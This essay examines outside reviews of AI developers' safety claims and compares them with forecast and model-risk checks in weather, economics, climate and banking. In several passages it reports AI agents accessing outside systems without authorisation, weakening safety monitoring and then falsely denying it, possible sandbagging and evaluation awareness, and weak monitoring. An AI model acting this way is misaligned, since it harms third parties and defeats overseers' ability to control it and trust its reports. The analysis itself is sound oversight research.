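Dismissing evaluations altogether would be an overcorrection, because the alternatives are worse. The programmers in METR's first trial found out that AI had slowed them down only because a controlled test measured it. Without evaluations, a regulator would have to rely on impressions like those programmers had, or on the AI developer's own claims.

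## Outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims

Regulators, customers and investors seldom see an AI company's evaluations in full. They usually get a safety claim, which is the company's public statement that the risk from an AI system is acceptable or below a threshold. A complete claim has a threshold, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and someone who vouches for the result.

Suppose a developer sets its safety threshold at breaking into a company's network without human help, and states that its model can't do this. Its evidence might be 50 failed attempts on a simulated network. The developer has to argue that the model would also fail on a real network and that it wasn't deliberately underperforming in the tests. An executive then signs off on the release. A reviewer can accept that all 50 attempts failed and still reject the developer's argument.

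In aviation and nuclear power, engineers write detailed arguments that a system is safe, called safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that explains, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a particular context. An argument that a model is safe for a company's own programmers to use does not show that it is safe to release to the public.

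Most of the people who vouch for these claims belong to the company making them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Two colleagues signed an internal review, and METR wrote an outside one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

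### Anthropic's claim of August 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. In one part, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. It had previously rated this risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content.

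The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims, which amount to the following:

1. The models probably don't have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that Anthropic has missed, should do little harm.
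5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from general misalignment that Anthropic has missed.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It rates hidden misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds taken alone, so its overall rating of "very unlikely" has to come from combining them.

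The four lines of evidence are weaker in combination if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each finding is three times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. If the findings are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1% (1 in 82). If a model that fools one check would fool them all, the four findings are no stronger than one, and the chance falls only to 25%.

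Evaluation awareness could make several checks fail together, and Anthropic lists it among the report's limitations. METR (2026) had raised the problem in March, in its review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise them. The August report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is not an independent judge of the risk from Claude models.

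### METR's October review

METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

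The example below uses invented numbers to show how a reviewer can accept a conclusion but reject most of the argument for it. The overall risk is the product of the chance that a model is misaligned without anyone knowing, the chance that safeguards then fail, and the chance that the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

| Who estimates, and for which model | Hidden misalignment | Safeguards fail | Capable enough | Overall risk |
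|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, present model | 2% | 30% | 1% | 0.006% |
| Sceptic, present model | 20% | 80% | 1% | 0.16% |
| Company, stronger model | 2% | 30% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Sceptic, stronger model | 20% | 80% | 50% | 8% |

Both might call the present risk low. Once the model is much more capable, the sceptic's estimate is 8%, and the disagreement about alignment and safeguards matters most. METR's agreement in October therefore gives little reassurance about later models.

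Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not look for evidence that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change its conclusions.

METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

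### Unsupported claims that may be true

A safety claim is false if the risk was above the threshold, and unsupported if the evidence doesn't establish that the risk was below it. Reviewers can often show that a claim is unsupported, but can seldom show that a claim of low risk is false, because catastrophes are too rare to test it.

In February, Anthropic claimed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

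Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If 15 people answer such a survey and none thinks the model can replace a researcher, as many as 18% of all staff could still think so (with 95% confidence). Staff can also be wrong about what a model does for them, as METR's trial with programmers had shown. METR added that AI could greatly speed up research, and so contribute to the danger, before it fully automated research.

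Someone who relied on the February claim for the reasons Anthropic gave was trusting it too much, even though the conclusion was probably correct.

### The November assessment of AI research

By the summer, Anthropic's models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, so it had less evidence that they could not automate research. It still rated the risk as low. METR then examined the question with much more access than it had for the October review, including a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data.

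METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought Anthropic's report understated how much AI was speeding up research, and that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Risk can be low even after that threshold is crossed, because it is supposed to prompt precautions before the danger becomes serious.

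Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying it was trying to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since a company worried about the speed of AI progress shouldn't publish instructions for going faster. The redactions also protect its commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

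On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Under Anthropic's policy, either an observed or an expected speed-up is enough, so the statement doesn't settle whether the models had crossed the threshold in July. The timing alone doesn't show that METR's review prompted the statement.

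### Errors of fact

Some of Anthropic's claims rested on facts that turned out to be wrong. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The earlier rating had relied partly on those classifiers.

Another error came to light because of an outside review. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts (records of test runs). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed.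 The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as severe.

AISI, the British government's testing institute, found similar behaviour in a cybersecurity test. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This 21% rate can't be compared with four incidents in 481 million transcripts, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and most of Anthropic's transcripts showed no sign of it. Both Anthropic and AISI ran their tests without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect released models, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use.

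Anthropic's explanation of these incidents was itself a safety claim. The company wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of criticisms, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Calvin's list and Amodei's reply.

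The testers in Anthropic's four incidents had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the connection was indeed a misconfiguration. That explains how the model could reach real systems, but not why it broke into them. It also doesn't explain the runs at AISI, where the connection was intentional.

### OpenAI's incidents, pauses and safety cases

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.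 One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported.

A count of published incidents is a poor measure of safety. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and detects 20% of them, while another has 50 and detects 80%. If both publish everything they find, the safer company will report 40 incidents and the more dangerous one 20. Publication also doesn't mean the people affected heard promptly, as the delay over the Medicare breach shows.

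In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

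During the second pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Delaying a product costs money, so the delay is better evidence that internal standards affect decisions than a press statement would be. However, outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI had set the bar, and the company announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it had a reason to look careful.

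On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to document a training run's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

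By 18 November the plans were more specific. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access and using its strongest models to keep testing the containment. A central system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A model also has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

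An outsider could easily check some of these claims, for example by ordering a halt without warning and timing it. But stopping a model quickly helps only if someone notices that it needs stopping, which such a drill can't test. No outside review of OpenAI's new safety cases seems to have appeared yet.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could start operating outside the companies' control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment covered only the four weeks to 16 March, so it did not cover the incidents in May and June.

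METR later published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that hundreds of agents took part. An investigation after an incident can establish what happened, but it comes too late to test the safety claim people relied on beforehand.

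### Can companies assess themselves?

One argument for self-assessment is that a company's staff know about mistakes no outsider would think to ask about. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a former sceptic credits the company with disclosing errors it could have hidden, such as training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and once leaving unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. These admissions are more credible than a clean record would be, because they hurt the company. But they can't show that it found all its mistakes, as the overlooked transcripts demonstrate.

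Amodei defends Anthropic's record by citing actions that lost it money or political support, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological requests aggressively and backing a California AI safety law. Critics reply that the company also dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility.

A company that sets its own safety thresholds can change them, and the August report includes revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision may correct a badly designed threshold, but a reader who sees the same rating in two reports has to check whether it means the same thing in both.

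Outside review has weaknesses too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. The companies also give METR access to their models and free usage. Benton, a safety researcher, left Anthropic to join METR. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

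Despite its ties, METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. It is harder to know whether METR would declare a risk unacceptable. In May, October and November it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low, and if those judgements were right, it had no reason to declare the risk unacceptable on those occasions.

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This answers some of Gyges's objections, but it gives METR no power to stop a release. The November redactions show that an evaluator who is free to publish a conclusion can still be unable to publish the reasons for it.

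### Overtrust, scrutiny or backlash

Safety claims can be overtrusted only if someone relies on them. The best-documented case is Anthropic itself, which relied for eleven months on classifiers with a gap it hadn't noticed. There is little public evidence that a regulator or a large customer made a decision because Anthropic had rated a risk "low" instead of "moderate", so it is hard to tell how much outsiders trusted these ratings.

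The evidence of growing scrutiny is stronger. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, examined one that the company had written as practice. A year later, METR had assessed four developers and had staff working inside one of them. Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk became less favourable over the same period, although more capable models might have led to that without outside pressure.

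A backlash would mean that people stopped relying on the companies' claims or products. Benton's resignation is a weaker sign of lost trust, because it reflects fear of what AI could soon do rather than disappointment with it. Benton argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. Polls show low confidence in AI companies, but the number of people using their products keeps growing.

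Critics could still overcorrect by treating every unsupported claim as false. Someone who concluded from METR's criticisms in May that Opus 4.6 was close to automating research would have contradicted METR's own view, which was based on more of the evidence.

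## Institutions that have steadied trust in models

Outside reviewers have been checking AI companies' safety claims for little more than a year. Weather services, economic forecasters, climate scientists and bank regulators have had much longer to develop routine checks, which can show how accurate a model is before a crisis does.

### Scoring weather forecasts

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army's weather service, reported that his experimental tornado forecasts were right more than 96% of the time. Most of them had correctly predicted no tornado. Critics pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98% of the time. But that person would have missed all 51 tornadoes that occurred, and Finley had forecast 28 of them.

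In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a better score for forecasts that state a probability. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the usual modern version is:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Exaggeration makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes rain has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70%, but 0.25 by forecasting 90%.

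Forecasters can also compare their scores with a naive benchmark. In a city where it rains on 20% of days, forecasting a 20% chance of rain every day gives an average score of 0.16. A forecaster who averages 0.10 has three eighths less error than the benchmark.

Routine scoring requires forecasters to state a probability for a clearly defined event, keep every forecast and compare it with what happened. The US weather service has given the public a percentage chance of rain since the 1960s. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that it rained about as often as forecasters in Chicago said it would. But doctors in a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead greatly overestimated the chance that patients with coughs had pneumonia. Forecasters may do better because they get feedback within a day, but doctors also have a reason to estimate high, because missing a case of pneumonia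 can be fatal.

Scoring doesn't help much if a forecaster has goals other than accuracy. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, so the channel had a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

Researchers already score forecasts of AI's abilities in similar ways. But AI companies usually describe the risk of catastrophe in words such as "low", which nobody can score without a probability and a deadline.

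### Official evaluations of economic forecasts

In 2010 the British government created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to take over official economic and budget forecasts from the Treasury, whose ministers had an interest in optimistic figures. By law, the OBR must assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report June 2026* (2026) separates ordinary differences between forecast and outcome from errors that staff would have corrected before publication if they had spotted them.

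The government relies on these evaluations too. When a member of the House of Lords asked how accurate the government thought the OBR was, Livermore (2026) replied for the Treasury in *Office for Budget Responsibility* by pointing to the OBR's own yearly report.

The OBR's record on productivity shows both the value and the limits of this duty. For years after 2010, it forecast that growth in output per hour would soon recover, and each time growth stayed weak. In its October 2017 evaluation, the OBR reviewed these misses and said it expected to cut its productivity forecast significantly, which it did the next month. The evaluations exposed the error, but the OBR took about seven years to act on it fully.

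A forecaster that publishes its errors also invites criticism. In June, Sledge (2026) reported in *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought* that the OBR had underestimated government borrowing by about £60 billion across successive forecasts. The headline used the word "blunder", although a forecast can miss without anyone having made a mistake. An office that hid its errors would avoid such headlines, but nobody could tell how far to rely on its forecasts.

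Trust in a forecaster depends on more than accuracy. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* records that its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December 2025 after outsiders gained early access to the November forecast. That was a failure of information security, unrelated to the forecast's accuracy.

The Bank of England had an outsider, Ben Bernanke, review its forecasting after it badly underestimated inflation in 2021 and 2022. He and a colleague spent three weeks at the Bank before its November 2023 interest rate decision, and he sat in on the private meetings where policymakers made it.

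The Bernanke review's 12 recommendations covered outdated software and models, learning from past errors, and explaining uncertainty to the public (Bank of England, 2024). Bernanke advised the Bank of England to stop highlighting its "fan chart", which surrounds a central forecast with bands of probability, and to describe alternative scenarios instead. The Bank accepted all 12 recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. *The Bernanke Review* (Aikman and Barwell, 2024) collects responses from economists who follow the Bank and discusses questions the review left open, such as whether policymakers should publish the interest rates they expect to set.

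The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compared the Bank's forecasts with four alternatives: an autoregression, a vector autoregression, its DSGE model run without human judgement, and a survey of outside forecasters. None of the alternatives would have outperformed the Bank over the past decade, and all of them became less accurate after 2020.

Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecasts. When staff re-ran the forecasts with the energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, about half the error disappeared, and other global shocks explained most of the rest. But these shocks don't fully explain why the Bank kept underestimating inflation and wage growth after 2022. It had also overestimated unemployment since 2015.

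Anyone who abandoned the Bank's forecasts after 2022 for one of the four alternatives would probably have gained nothing, so switching would have been an overcorrection. The Bank was evaluating its own forecasts, but it published its code and gave the alternatives only the data available when it made each forecast.

The Bank's forecasts depend on assumptions about things like interest rates and energy prices. Taylor, one of the Bank's policymakers, points out in the speech *Central reservations* that a "what-if" forecast will justifiably miss if its assumptions don't come true. That is a fair defence, but it could excuse almost any miss unless someone re-runs the forecast with the actual values. When Haitovsky and colleagues did this for the American forecasts of the 1960s, the forecasts got worse.

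AI developers have no comparable duty to publish a yearly report on how accurate their earlier risk ratings were. Anthropic has disclosed some of its errors, but it chose which ones to examine and when.

### Shared climate experiments and graded language

Climate scientists compare their models through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1995. Each modelling centre runs the same core experiments. In one, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, doubling in about 70 years. In another, it quadruples instantly. A third simulates the climate since the 1850s. The centres put their results in a public archive in a common format, so researchers who didn't build a model can look for its faults.

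This arrangement helped scientists identify and correct for the "hot models" within about three years. It can't reveal an error that every model shares, though, and many climate models share code and approximations. If 30 models had independent errors of similar size, the error of their average would typically be about 18% of a single model's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 57%, roughly the same as averaging three independent models.

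AI has shared benchmarks, but developers often run them with different software and settings. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and government institutes from several countries have run joint tests since 2024. No public archive holds full records of the leading models' safety tests, but a complete archive could reveal dangerous information or let developers train their models on the test questions.

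The IPCC has also tried to make its authors' uncertainty easier to compare. They rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and on how far experts agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. At the other end of the scale, "unlikely" means no more than 33%, "very unlikely" no more than 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1%. For anything between 33% and 66%, the authors write "about as likely as not".

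In a 2014 study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people tended to read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended when the terms appeared without numbers. Printing the numbers next to the terms brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meanings.

Graded terms can also make a weak claim look rigorous. The IPCC's 2007 report rated the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high". The claim, which came from a campaign group's report, was wrong, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010. A review that year by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, found that the IPCC had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them.

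AI companies have no common scale of this kind. When Anthropic changed its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", readers could tell that the rating had gone up but not by how much. An agreed scale would let a developer and a reviewer check whether they mean the same thing by "low", though it wouldn't ensure that either one's rating was correct.

### The Aqua Book

In August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to run trains on the west coast main line between London and Scotland. Virgin Trains, which already ran them, challenged the decision in court. In October the department cancelled the award because officials had found serious errors in how it calculated the financial guarantee each bidder had to provide. A parliamentary committee estimated that this cost taxpayers at least £50 million.

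One spreadsheet tool gave amounts in constant prices, but officials treated them as cash. If prices rise by 3% a year, a guarantee of £100 million in today's prices has to be worth £156 million in 15 years, so the mistake made the guarantees too small. Checking the arithmetic alone would not have saved the award, because officials also departed from the tool's results when they set the final amounts and treated the bidders inconsistently.

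Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed how departments check their models, and in 2013 counted more than 500 that were critical to government business. The Treasury published detailed guidance, the Aqua Book, in 2015. It separates the person who commissions an analysis from the analyst who carries it out and the "assurer" who checks it. Each critical model also needs a senior official responsible for it. Checks should be proportionate to what could go wrong, and analysts should explain how uncertain their results are.

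There is little evidence on whether the Aqua Book prevented errors. In *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, still found weak analysis of uncertainty and too little openness about important models.

A model can also lose public trust when its arithmetic is correct. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to award grades after the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams. It lowered about 39% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed, partly based on each school's past results. After protests, the government abandoned the algorithm within days and accepted the teachers' grades. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before. No assurer could have settled whether it was fair to limit pupils' grades because of how earlier pupils at their school had done.

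The AI companies' internal reviews resemble the Aqua Book's separation of analyst and assurer, but at both OpenAI and Anthropic the people who check a risk assessment work for the company that wants to release the model.

### SR 11-7 and effective challenge

American bank regulators set out the most detailed rules for checking models after the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, covered every quantitative model a bank used, from credit scores to VaR. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

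Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. Each is of little use without the others. A reviewer whose bonus depends on a trading desk's profits may understand the desk's model well and still approve it too easily. An outside professor may be expert and impartial, but the bank can ignore their findings.

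Under SR 11-7, reviewers had three main tasks:

- **Examine the design.** They checked whether theory and evidence supported the model's assumptions, and changed its inputs to find conditions in which it became unreliable.
- **Monitor its use.** They recorded how often staff overrode the model. If the overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision.
- **Compare its results with outcomes.** For VaR, this included checking whether exceedances came in clusters, which the Basel backtest ignored.

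The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called for reviewers to have explicit authority to take problems to senior managers. Banks were to review every model at least once a year and restrict or reject any with serious faults. If a lack of data prevented proper testing, senior managers needed to know this before they relied on the results.

The regulators also warned against relying on complaints from a model's users, who are less likely to question results that favour them. They considered validation especially important in calm periods, when risk estimates can become too optimistic.

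The regulators suggested that a bank could show that its reviewers had influence by pointing to a pattern of cases in which they got a model changed. The failures are better documented than these cases, which outsiders can't count because banks keep most of the records private.

In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, JP Morgan's investment office adopted a new VaR model that roughly halved its reported risk. The bank's reviewers had approved the model under pressure to finish quickly and did not provide effective challenge. Staff ran it by copying figures between spreadsheets, and one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 10 to 12, the correct result was 18% (2 ÷ 11), but the spreadsheet gave 9% (2 ÷ 22). The office lost about $6.2 billion that year on its "London Whale" trades.

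Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, is a later example. Its model had shown that a rise in interest rates could cost the bank more than its limits allowed. The Federal Reserve's review of the collapse found that managers responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, which removed the warning without reducing the risk.

### SR 26-2 and AI in banks

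On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares the two.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | No size threshold at first | Mainly those with assets over $30 billion |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set frequency |
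| Reviewers' independence | Detailed advice, including on pay | "Sufficient independence" |
| The board's role | Approve policies every year | Clear roles and accountability |
| Models bought from vendors | Included contingency plans | No explicit mention of contingency plans |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The guidance still includes effective challenge, but regulators now have less power to insist on it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote says they may still act against unsafe practices resulting from poor management of model risk. So a reviewer who wants to block a profitable model can no longer warn managers that regulators will criticise the bank simply for departing from the guidance.

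The case for the change is reasonable. A bank could waste money reviewing a harmless model every year, and SR 26-2 lets the bank concentrate on models that affect large portfolios or important decisions. But the regulators published no figures on how many errors the yearly reviews had caught, so it is unclear how much protection banks will lose.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly but objects that nothing replaced them. It gives the example of several AI agents working in sequence, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued with the guidance, promises a request for information about banks' use of AI.

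Regulators filled part of the gap that autumn. In September, an association of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

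On 4 November OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. It suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. A basic program that can make payments may therefore need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. OCC staff prepared the framework with help from AI, and a human reviewed and approved it.

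Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards for banks. It gives examiners better questions to ask, but a bank that answers them poorly hasn't broken a rule. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing the growing risks from AI, urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

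### The weakness of before-and-after evidence

Results can improve after an institution is created even if the institution has no effect, because governments usually act after something has gone badly wrong, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one. Suppose a forecaster's average error is 1 point in half of all years and 3 points in the other half, purely by chance. If reform always follows a 3-point year, the error in the next year will average 2 points, which is a third lower, even if the reform does nothing.

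Other changes often happen at the same time as these institutions take hold. Weather forecasts improved as scoring became routine, but forecasters also gained satellites and much faster computers. Banks adopted SR 11-7 while regulators were raising banks' capital requirements.

The FDIC, which supervises many smaller banks, adopted SR 11-7 in 2017, six years after the Federal Reserve and the OCC. Researchers could estimate the guidance's effect by comparing losses from faulty models at similar banks under the different regulators during those years. No such study seems to exist, and it would be hard to do because banks rarely disclose which losses a model caused.

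The evidence that these institutions expose errors is stronger than the evidence that they prevent harm or keep trust steady. The OBR's evaluations showed that it had been too optimistic about productivity, and the climate archive helped reveal the hot models. Nobody has measured whether people's reliance on those forecasts then moved closer to what the forecasts' accuracy justified.

### AI's version of these institutions

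Governments now test some AI models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute does so by agreement with developers and publishes some of its findings. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

The American system is less voluntary than it sounds. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal affairs site Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The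 Information. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government restricts the most dangerous models or treats companies equally.

Independent evaluators such as METR publish more but have less power. The table applies the standard of effective challenge to both.

| | Bank reviewers under SR 11-7 | METR | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Bank employees with no stake in the model | Outside the companies, but relies on them for access | Outside the companies, but open to political pressure |
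| Expertise | Knowledge of modelling and the business | Specialists, but few of them | Hard to judge from outside |
| Power to force changes | Could have a model restricted or rejected | Can publish conclusions but not stop a release | Has forced a company to withdraw models |

International agreements have not filled the gap. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). That wording lets each company decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta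 did not sign.

Better agreements could give reviewers more access and authority, but they couldn't supply the frequent outcomes that make weather forecasts easy to score. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 0.1% and a critic puts it at 5%. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0025. Both look excellent, and the outcome is almost no evidence about whose estimate was better.

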